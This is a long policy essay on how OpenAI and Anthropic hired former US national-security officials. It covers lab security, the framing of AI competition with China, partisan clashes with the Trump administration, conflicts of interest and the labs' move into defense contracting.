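After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company wasn't doing enough to keep out foreign spies. According to TheBlaze, he later said that OpenAI had fired him in the spring of 2024. OpenAI has denied that his warnings were the reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2 and the insider-threat program at level 3, so a lab that followed their order would protect whistleblowers before it began watching its staff closely.

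Research may also become less open. The level 4 measures include reviewing papers and social media posts before publication, restricting foreign travel and banning outside devices from secure areas. Level 5 also bans remote work with sensitive methods and may include living quarters on site. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting any particular secret justified the expense.

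Labs in a close race have a strong reason to reject security measures that slow them down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board got the same impression. But in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. That is a large sacrifice of speed, though it came years after the first warnings.

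### Whether the programs work

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was among the world's most targeted organizations and that its recent actions showed its security program "identifying risks and responding decisively." Anthropic told the Financial Times that it used strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

Public evidence is limited. In the clearest success, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter emailed malware to OpenAI employees in 2024, and OpenAI said its existing controls had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes (Fortune, 2024). This is OpenAI's own account, and email filtering is a standard defense that doesn't require former intelligence officers.

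The recording device is more relevant. OpenAI found it, which is some evidence that the program can catch an insider. But if the charges are true, the engineer had already planted it in a room used by the company's top executives.

The low security ratings don't prove that the recruits have failed. Many arrived in 2026, and restructuring a company's code and offices can take years. The recruits may also lack authority. RAND's level 4 calls for a security team that can refuse to compromise when other parts of the company object, but 虎嗅网 reports that security teams at these companies have no veto.

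A year without a known breach would prove little, since a lab might have stopped every spy or failed to notice any. A better test is to stage attacks on the lab. RAND's security level 3 already calls for an elite outside team, with access to the lab's designs and code, to attempt attacks, including ones an insider could carry out. Even a short public summary of the results would be better evidence of a lab's security than the number of former FBI and CIA officers it employs.

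## Former officials and the labs' arguments about China and national security

In their dealings with Washington, the labs present China as a rival as well as a possible thief. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, says China must not overtake the United States in AI and asks the government to act accordingly. Critics object to this national-security framing. Former officials like Chhabra may have brought it into the labs, or the labs may have hired them because they already shared that framing.

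### Securitization

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitization" for the process that turns a subject into a security matter. It begins with a "securitizing move," in which someone with authority, usually a political leader or an official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The subject is securitized only if the audience accepts this claim. The government can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as bans, secrecy or emergency powers.

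A country can securitize a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so the theory doesn't establish whether the threat is real. But securitizing an issue cuts debate short, so the scholars who developed the theory generally preferred to handle problems through normal politics.

At the 2025 Aspen Security Forum, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI cited a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, that put trust in AI at 30-something percent in the United States, Britain and other Western countries, and 70-something percent in China and the developing world. She worried that America could win the race to build the technology and then find its people too scared to use it. Low trust may be a sensible reaction to a risky product, but talking about AI as a race with China makes it look like a weakness that the country needs to fix.

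### The October 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the first US national security strategy for AI. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented it to military officers and other officials. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that America's lead was "not guaranteed" and that even a country with the best models could lose to one that deployed AI faster.

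The memorandum has most of the elements of securitization. A senior official declared a threat to the American lead, and the audience included people who would have to carry out the response. But the measures were fairly mild. Agencies were to speed up visas for AI experts, treat the threat of spying on AI companies as a top intelligence priority and find easier ways to work with vendors such as the leading labs.

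Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" and that misused AI could undermine democratic institutions. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own. Sullivan argued that safety would help the military move faster, just as safety standards had allowed early railroads to run faster trains. He also defended talking to China about AI risks.

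US officials told the think tank CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired Biden's national security memorandum on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that called for a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms. Biden's memorandum proposed nothing so drastic, but it evidently treated AI as a technology that might decide a long contest between great powers.

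The memorandum doesn't name those authors, and Sullivan thanked colleagues at the NSC, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies only as a group. Two of the people most likely to have shaped it later worked with Anthropic: Chhabra, then the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, and Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan described the memorandum as a statement of "our vision".

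Mulligan said at Aspen that the Trump administration was building on foundational work by "Tarun and Ben and others" to get national security agencies to adopt AI. "Ben" is presumably Buchanan. The Daily Beast reported in a political gossip newsletter that he advises Anthropic, but gave no details of the role. Chhabra is therefore the only lab employee for whom there is strong evidence of work on the memorandum, and that evidence is his government job and Mulligan's remark rather than a list of drafters.

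No public evidence connects Sasha Baker to the drafting. She joined OpenAI two months before Biden signed the document, though she held a senior Pentagon post when work on it began. Other officials who worked on the administration's AI policies didn't go to labs. Michael Horowitz, who helped write them, according to Breaking Defense, returned to academia.

### Chhabra in office and at Anthropic

At the NSC from 2021 to 2025, Chhabra led work on developing policy on export controls, investment in and from China, and data security, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. The best-known result was the October 2022 limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips.

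Chhabra has defended the same policy at Anthropic, sometimes in the same words. In 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In September 2025 Chhabra explained the thinking behind that phrase in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the idea of keeping a rival just two generations behind had become popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America had no major enemy. He thinks China's preparations for war require a return to the stricter Cold War approach.

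Three months later, Chhabra used Sullivan's phrase again in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his written statement for a Senate subcommittee. He divided the competition into three contests, as he had at Aspen and on ChinaTalk: building the best models, getting other countries to use American AI, and getting American companies and agencies to adopt it. He had told the Aspen audience that the United States could win the first two and still suffer a "strategic surprise" if its military was slow to use the technology.

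His position did change in some ways after he left government. He told the Senate that the Biden administration, in which he had led this work, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He had been gentler on ChinaTalk, where he said that of course he could have done more, and faster. He also said at Aspen that he "wholeheartedly" supported the Trump administration's pursuit of AI dominance. He may have meant it, but Anthropic also needed to get along with that administration.

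He also made a new proposal, asking Congress and the administration to consider stopping companies based in China from using American frontier models, including through cloud services and foreign subsidiaries. This would apply the reasoning behind the chip controls to the product that Anthropic sells.

Chhabra's most urgent request was about Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that the company wanted to sell to China. He warned that relaxing the controls would eventually look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales and take a 25% cut for the government. In the theory's terms, Chhabra had made a securitizing move, and Trump, the most important member of his audience, had rejected it.

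Tarun Chhabra's February 2026 testimony to a congressional commission on China (*Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*, Chhabra 2026) was mostly about India, which he called the most important "swing state" in the technology competition. He suggested that the United States and India agree on criteria for trusted AI and use them to shut out vendors controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. He openly described the commercial benefits of similar rules for telecommunications equipment and connected cars, writing that such barriers work like "an extremely prohibitive tariff" and would give trusted companies a shared market of nearly 1.8 billion people.

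An AI company would have little reason to object to that kind of protection. Chhabra signed the testimony as a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and didn't mention Anthropic in it. The commission disclosed his job at Anthropic in a short biography, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*. The commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, was on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

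Still, Chhabra's views on chips probably don't come from his employer. He held them before Anthropic hired him, and export controls are popular among people who have worked on technology and national security in government. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith also urged Congress to preserve the controls. Feith, a former NSC senior director for technology and national security, works at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, rather than at a lab.

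### What the position cost Anthropic

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or another restricted country. It already refused to serve China itself, but Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Chhabra's reasons for the change were that Chinese law can compel companies to help the country's military and intelligence services, that Chinese apps built on Claude could compete with American ones, and that heavy use by these customers made it harder to spot anyone copying Claude through distillation.

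Chhabra told the Senate that the company had put national security ahead of its near-term profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the decision had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That figure, the company's own estimate, is more than the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and over 100 times the sum the Pentagon had committed. The ban also benefited Anthropic by protecting it from being copied. Chhabra called the ban "very much a leadership decision," consistent with what Amodei had long said about China.

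Supporting limits on chip exports is a less convincing sacrifice. The limits mostly cost Nvidia, while they slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. But supporting them can strain Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia, which had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company two weeks before Chhabra asked the Senate to oppose Nvidia's H200 sales. That timing suggests Anthropic's concern about China is more than a sales pitch.

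### Did the framing come before the hires?

The order of events is different at the two companies.

| Date | Lab | Statement or hire |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI | Sam Altman calls for cooperation with Chinese researchers on AI safety |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Amodei asks the Senate to secure the AI supply chain |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Mulligan joins |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Paul Nakasone joins the board |
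| July 2024 | OpenAI | Altman calls for a "democratic vision" for AI |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Baker joins |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | The company publishes its approach to national security |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Chhabra joins |

Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 was mainly about misuse. He warned that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks. But his first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, so that the United States could maintain its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. That recommendation was close to the policy Chhabra was then running at the NSC.

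*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, is mostly about the good AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development, but its section on peace and governance proposes an "entente strategy." A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. A footnote credits the term to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the research institute that grew out of US military planning, so Amodei evidently picked up some ideas from the national security world by reading.

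Chhabra can't have introduced Anthropic to arguments that Amodei was making two years earlier. Michael Sellitto, who had worked on cybersecurity at the NSC, might have had some influence, since his public biographies don't include the date he joined. But the company's leaders had clearly adopted the framing before they hired Chhabra, its best-known advocate. In Congress, Jack Clark, a co-founder and former journalist, made much the same case as Chhabra under the heading "Democratic versus Authoritarian AI" (Clark, 2025). When James Baker arrived in 2026 to study competition with China, among other things, the company had been discussing the subject publicly for nearly three years.

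Former officials may have made more difference at OpenAI. In June 2023 Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and emphasized cooperation with Chinese researchers. In a Washington Post article 13 months later, he described a choice between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one. Mulligan and Nakasone had joined OpenAI in the meantime. In a later statement on national security, OpenAI argued that democracies should keep leading in AI. It published the statement on the same day as Biden's memorandum, two months after Baker arrived.

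The timing fits the idea that the new recruits changed OpenAI's language, but it doesn't prove it. Washington had become more hostile to China, and OpenAI was seeking government help with chips and energy. The language could also have come from other people at the company. Chris Lehane, the political strategist who has run its global affairs since 2024, has often talked about democratic AI and did not come from the Pentagon.

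### "Democratic AI"

OpenAI uses the phrase "democratic AI" in both sales and lobbying. Its OpenAI for Countries program helps foreign governments build data centers and use the company's products. In the program's undated security policy, OpenAI promises partners "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to authoritarian systems. OpenAI also says there that it works with the US officials who oversee export controls, and that partner countries commit to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project in the United States. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites a letter that OpenAI sent to Congress in February 2026 about "American-Led, Democratic AI."

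The term has some substance. At Aspen, Mulligan said that OpenAI publishes the values it tries to teach its models and that Chinese companies are not open about theirs. Users can at least argue about values they can read. But she also said that AI companies choose the values themselves, with no real regulation or oversight, which is not how democracies usually make decisions.

The first partner in OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it is better for the Emirates to use American technology than Chinese, but that is an argument about alliances, and "democratic" here seems to mean little more than "American." Anthropic has also made compromises, including accepting investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025.

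### Sasha Baker and human judgment

Sasha Baker, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, has instead emphasized human judgment in public. In April 2026 she told a conference that the government would have to train a generation of analysts, service members and diplomats to keep applying "appropriate human judgment" when they use AI. She said AI could help with everything from paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle," but that no large language model, including OpenAI's, is foolproof. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* reported the remarks.

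Baker acknowledged that the phrase comes from the Pentagon. It has been in the directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and officials updated the directive in 2023, the year she served as the department's acting policy chief. Like Chhabra, she has kept a position from her old job. But she was arguing for competent use rather than declaring a threat, so securitization doesn't describe her remarks very well. Her plan to take OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technology is ordinary policy work.

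The words later appeared in OpenAI's July 2026 principles. Baker may have helped put them there, though a company with a Pentagon contract had good reason to adopt its customer's vocabulary anyway. The phrase suits both sides because it leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. It also places more responsibility on the person using the model than on the company that made it.

The government can change what the phrase requires. In June 2026 Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the directive, Breaking Defense reported. Horowitz called the update common sense because the technology had changed, and he saw more continuity with Biden's policies than the administration's rhetoric suggested.

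### Does a lead buy time?

Amodei made a safety argument for a lead over China in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay about understanding what happens inside AI models. If democracies are well ahead, he argued, they can spend part of that lead on making their systems safe before building much more powerful ones. If China is only a few months behind, any pause could hand it the advantage. Clark told Congress that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" because America also had to get safety right.

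Whether export controls can provide that time depends heavily on how soon AI transforms military and economic power. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that there was almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips. He wanted to slow China down over the next few years because Anthropic expected transformative AI within about three. If that forecast is right, even a temporary advantage could be decisive. If the change takes 20 years, China will have time to catch up, and the controls will have given it another reason to try. Chhabra responds that China had already decided to stop depending on American technology after the first Trump administration acted against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei.

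Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made points that supported each side in April 2026. He said that export controls were no panacea but "have bought us some time," as quoted in *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing*. But he also wrote in his statement, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the United States may be racing toward a goal that China isn't pursuing, though China could still benefit greatly from the AI it does build.

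The bigger weakness in the argument is that nobody has committed to using the lead to slow down. Chhabra's Senate statement recommends testing models before release and publishing the results, but it doesn't say how far ahead America must be before it can slow down, and the goal of a lead "as large as possible" sets no such point. A lead over China also doesn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other, and a lab that fears losing to a rival may be less willing to delay a model for alignment work.

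Chhabra's best example of the threat complicates his case. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, with the AI carrying out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attacks were a real danger and support his call for tighter limits on who can use these models. But the hackers didn't need China to catch up with America, because they were using an American model. A larger American lead would have given them a better tool unless Anthropic had also kept them out.

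The framing also tends to lead to policies that help the labs. At Aspen, Chhabra called for more power plants, faster permits, financing for American data centers abroad, and quicker adoption of AI by the military. Mulligan, who has a commercial interest in AI adoption, said the biggest risk from AI was "keeping on doing things the same way." These policies may be right, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers shows that a lab will sometimes follow the argument at a cost. Still, it's reasonable to be more skeptical of the argument when a lab uses it to sell its products.

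### When the state takes the argument seriously

A company that persuades the government its product is vital to national security can't control how the government responds. In June 2026 a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

On June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI to replace Biden's. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The same day, he told reporters he was open to the government owning stakes in major AI labs, The Star reported in *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026).

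Trump would probably have wanted control over military AI even without Anthropic's arguments about China, but those arguments made it harder for the company to claim that its models were an ordinary commercial product. Chhabra had told the Senate that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first. The administration agreed but believed that the government, rather than the company, should decide what that meant.

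## Party ties and conflicts of interest

A former official's contacts are most useful while the people they know are still in office. After an election, many of those people lose their jobs, and their successors may take the hire as a sign of which party the lab prefers. This is less of a risk with career officers such as Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA under both Trump and Biden, than with political appointees such as Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's NSC.

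Anthropic hired several former Biden officials after Trump returned to office. Elizabeth Kelly joined in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast, and Chhabra and Benjamin Merkel, Biden's former liaison to the Senate, also joined that year. They were available because their party had lost the election. Anthropic probably hired them for their expertise, since a company that mainly wanted access to the new administration would have hired other people.

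### The attacks on Anthropic's hires

The hires aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, two people told The Information. In June 2025 Anthropic nearly gave its top government relations job to a Republican, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. In March 2026 the company made Heck its head of public policy. Conservatives objected, including Katie Miller, the wife of White House adviser Stephen Miller. Fox News reported that Heck had used the hashtag "#DumpTrump" in a 2020 post.

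David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025). In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, Axios, 2025). He meant that Anthropic was scaring people into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

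Dario Amodei replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior officials who had served under Trump. He also pointed out that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan.

The attacks continued after the reply. On March 1, 2026, two days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. The group also said that the officials behind a Biden plan to limit AI to a few large companies were now at Anthropic. But it named none of them, and it took its description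 of the plan from the investor Marc Andreessen, a critic of Biden's policies.

In September 2026 a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. It attacked Amodei for his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to get the most good out of charitable giving. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also reported that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals. The White House had personal objections to Amodei too. One senior official said colleagues had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

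### Did party ties cause the 2026 break?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, gave some support to the idea that staffing mattered. He said he didn't want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model with a bias based on "their constitution, their culture, their people," according to The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?* (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.) Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he announced his ban.

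The Daily Wire also reports that Chhabra's national security team was involved in the negotiations, so at least one former Biden official was probably close to the talks. The article puts Michael's fear of a shutdown during an operation next to Chhabra's remark that Anthropic catches misuse and turns it off. This is misleading because Chhabra was talking about Russia, China and North Korea, not American forces.

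Michael spoke mostly about the contract. The Biden administration had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2024, and Michael was astonished to find that they ruled out using its AI to plan a strike or move a satellite. Anthropic offered exceptions, including one for responding to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael replied that he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in an earlier clash, in December 2025, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let Claude be used for missile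 defense. Whichever account is right, the argument was about who controls a model in an emergency, and it could have happened even if everyone at Anthropic had been a Republican.

On a podcast in late March, Sacks said his past issues with Anthropic came from its support for a system in which companies would need the federal government's permission to release models or sell chips abroad. He called this a "philosophical objection," according to MRC Free Speech America.

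The comparison with OpenAI also counts against the partisan explanation. When OpenAI got its classified deal in February 2026, two former Biden officials, Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, were leading its national security work. A third, former White House chips coordinator Aaron Chatterji, had become its chief economist, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration*. In January, the company had hired Ann O'Leary, a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, as its vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026).

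The Revolving Door Project later counted more former Biden officials at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The count shows that a lab could employ many Biden officials and still do business with Trump's Pentagon, but it doesn't establish which company was more Democratic in February.

Hiring Republicans did not protect Anthropic. Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, had recently joined its board. Josh Hodges, a Republican on its advisory council, told Fox News that Anthropic was "putting America first" and cited the revenue it had given up by cutting off Chinese-linked customers.

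By April the White House was repairing relations with Anthropic, which still employed the Biden hires. Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to Tech Brew's *Washington just can’t quit Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon kept fighting in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, suggested in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that other agencies didn't want to be bound by "effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon."

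The two chief executives differed more than their staffs did. Sam Altman had courted the administration, while Amodei had reportedly endorsed Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. Trump's allies already distrusted Anthropic, and its Biden hires made it easy for them to portray the company as partisan. The hires probably made the dispute more bitter and harder to settle, but the evidence that they started it is weak.

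Critics also suspected a conflict of interest inside the Pentagon. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reports, citing financial disclosures, that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic. If so, he stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But an official with no investments could have had the same objections to the contract, and it was Trump and Hegseth who decided to ban and blacklist the company.

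### Dan Driscoll

Republican connections can lose their value too. Dan Driscoll, a former Army officer and a law school classmate of Vice President JD Vance, resigned as Secretary of the Army in September 2026 after 18 months. Rogelberg reports that Driscoll had clashed with Hegseth over promotions and how far to modernize. The Pentagon had ousted the Army's top general, Randy George, in April, and General Christopher Donahue, who championed drones, had resigned in June.

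Driscoll joined OpenAI on November 2 as a senior counselor, a newly created role. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, focusing particularly on helping US allies use it responsibly. The company also expects him to support the "buildout of democratic AI."

The focus on allies suits Driscoll, who made several trips to Europe as Army secretary to negotiate with Ukrainian and European officials over ending the war with Russia. He also secretly met Russian officials in the Middle East. OpenAI said the hire builds on Daybreak, its cyber defense program for allies and partners, which it has opened to Ukraine (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). Driscoll's contacts in Kyiv may therefore be more useful to OpenAI than his contacts at the Pentagon, where Hegseth is still in charge.

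Gwanhoo Lee, the American University professor, told Rogelberg that the job could raise some conflict-of-interest concerns. One possible concern is that Driscoll joined OpenAI soon after pushing the Army toward commercial software instead of products built specially for the military, a policy that helps companies like OpenAI. People have urged the Pentagon to make this change since the 1980s, and there is no public evidence that he favored OpenAI or had a job there in mind.

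His knowledge of the Army's plans and budgets is another concern, because OpenAI's competitors don't have it. Federal law bars officials of his rank from lobbying their former department for at least a year. The ban limits his work for OpenAI at the Pentagon, but not his meetings with most foreign governments.

Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. In OpenAI's announcement, he said he was joining to help the United States and its allies put the technology to work "responsibly, for the people who keep us safe." His statement addresses concerns about military AI but not about conflicts of interest.

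### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025, while Driscoll was secretary, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. Reservists serve part-time, so an executive can advise the Army without leaving a company that wants to sell to it.

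The usual remedy is recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests. Federal law generally requires officials, including reserve officers on duty, to recuse themselves when a specific matter would affect their finances or their employer's. If the Army were choosing between OpenAI and a rival, Weil would have to stay out of the decision. McGrew had already left OpenAI, so his recusal would depend on whether he had kept any shares.

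Recusal works less well for general advice. An executive who persuades the Army to buy more commercial AI, or to buy it faster, may help every company that sells it without working on any particular contract. Sankar's manifesto, from the year before he became an officer, gave this kind of advice. He presumably believes it, and the Army may well benefit from hearing it.

Joseph Larson of OpenAI also has a dual role, as a Marine Corps reservist. His position is less unusual because his military career began before he had a commercial interest, but the potential conflict is similar.

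### Preparing for the next administration

Both labs have continued to hire from both parties. In June 2026, OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's own governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Ball had publicly sympathized with Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. In September, OpenAI reportedly hired Jessica Schumer, a daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, for government outreach (Valora, *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter amid regulatory talks*, 2026).

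The Revolving Door Project reports that Anthropic has hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May. In August Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Obama aide and California Supreme Court justice, its first chief global affairs officer. He had served since January on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, and gave up that seat to take the job, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reports that Anthropic announced a program in October to advise serious presidential candidates of both parties before the 2028 election.

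The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep senior people from the AI industry out of high-level posts, especially those that deal with AI policy or procurement. It believes the companies hire former officials for the same reason they lobby, to get light regulation and large contracts. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, not counting payments to outside firms.

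Sacks and the Revolving Door Project object to some of the same people for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks they bring Democratic regulation into Anthropic, while the watchdog expects them to bring the industry's interests back into a Democratic government. Chhabra doesn't fit either account very well, since he defended the same chip export controls in both jobs.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden and later Anthropic, argued that government needs people who understand the technology. He was responding to a different accusation, but the same argument is the reply to the watchdog. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he had entered the White House through a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown University continued to pay him, and the government reimbursed the university.

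Buchanan's research center at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a charity funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls that Buchanan had helped design. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from the inside.

Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and spent his career working for American leadership in AI. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is a simpler explanation than Moskovitz steering chip policy through a university.

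A Democratic administration could follow the watchdog's advice and still find experts, since many of Biden's AI staff went to universities and think tanks. But few of them would have seen how a lab tests an unreleased model or decides whether to release it. Hiring from universities wouldn't end the accusations either. Buchanan came from a university, and his critics still linked him to an Anthropic investor.

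## Did the hires cause the turn to defense work?

According to Burke's investigation of OpenAI, the company hired more than a dozen government insiders, who then helped it enter the defense market. As Jacobin put it, they are helping OpenAI "cash in" on the Trump administration's military spending. If the hires caused the turn, then without them the labs would have stayed out of defense work or entered it much later.

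The hires and the contracts may have come in the same years for other reasons. The labs may have decided to sell to the military and then looked for people who knew how. Money, competition and government demand may have led to both. Or the labs may have been moving into defense work anyway, and the former officials affected how fast and on what terms.

| Explanation | What should come first | How the labs should differ |
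|---|---|---|
| The hires drove the turn | Former officials arrive, then policies loosen | Labs with more of them move earlier and refuse less |
| The turn drove the hires | Policies loosen, then recruiting picks up | Labs hire for work they have already chosen |
| Money, competition and demand drove both | The government wants the technology before either happens | Labs move at about the same time, whoever works there |
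| The hires changed the speed and terms | Former officials arrive before the later deals, but not necessarily before the first step | All labs go the same way, but at different speeds and with different limits |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Pentagon demand could lead a lab to change its policy, the new policy could lead it to hire a former official, and that official could then negotiate a better contract. The claim that the hires caused the turn to defense work needs the most rigorous test, because it is the only explanation in which the labs' military work depended on whom they hired.

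### OpenAI's dates

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The rewritten policy still prohibited users from harming people, including by developing or using weapons, but it no longer had a general ban on military use, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

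| Date | Policy or deal | Former officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Military ban in force | Anna Makanju joins the staff, Will Hurd the board |
| 2023 | Pentagon reportedly tests OpenAI's models through Microsoft | – |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops the ban | – |
| February 2024 | – | Katrina Mulligan joins |
| June 2024 | – | Paul Nakasone joins the board |
| August 2024 | – | Sasha Baker joins |
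| October 2024 | OpenAI describes its review process for national security work | – |
| June 2025 | Pentagon agreement | – |
| July 2025 | – | Joseph Larson joins |
| February 2026 | Agreement covering classified networks | – |

Mulligan joined OpenAI the month after it dropped the ban, Nakasone five months after and Baker seven months after.

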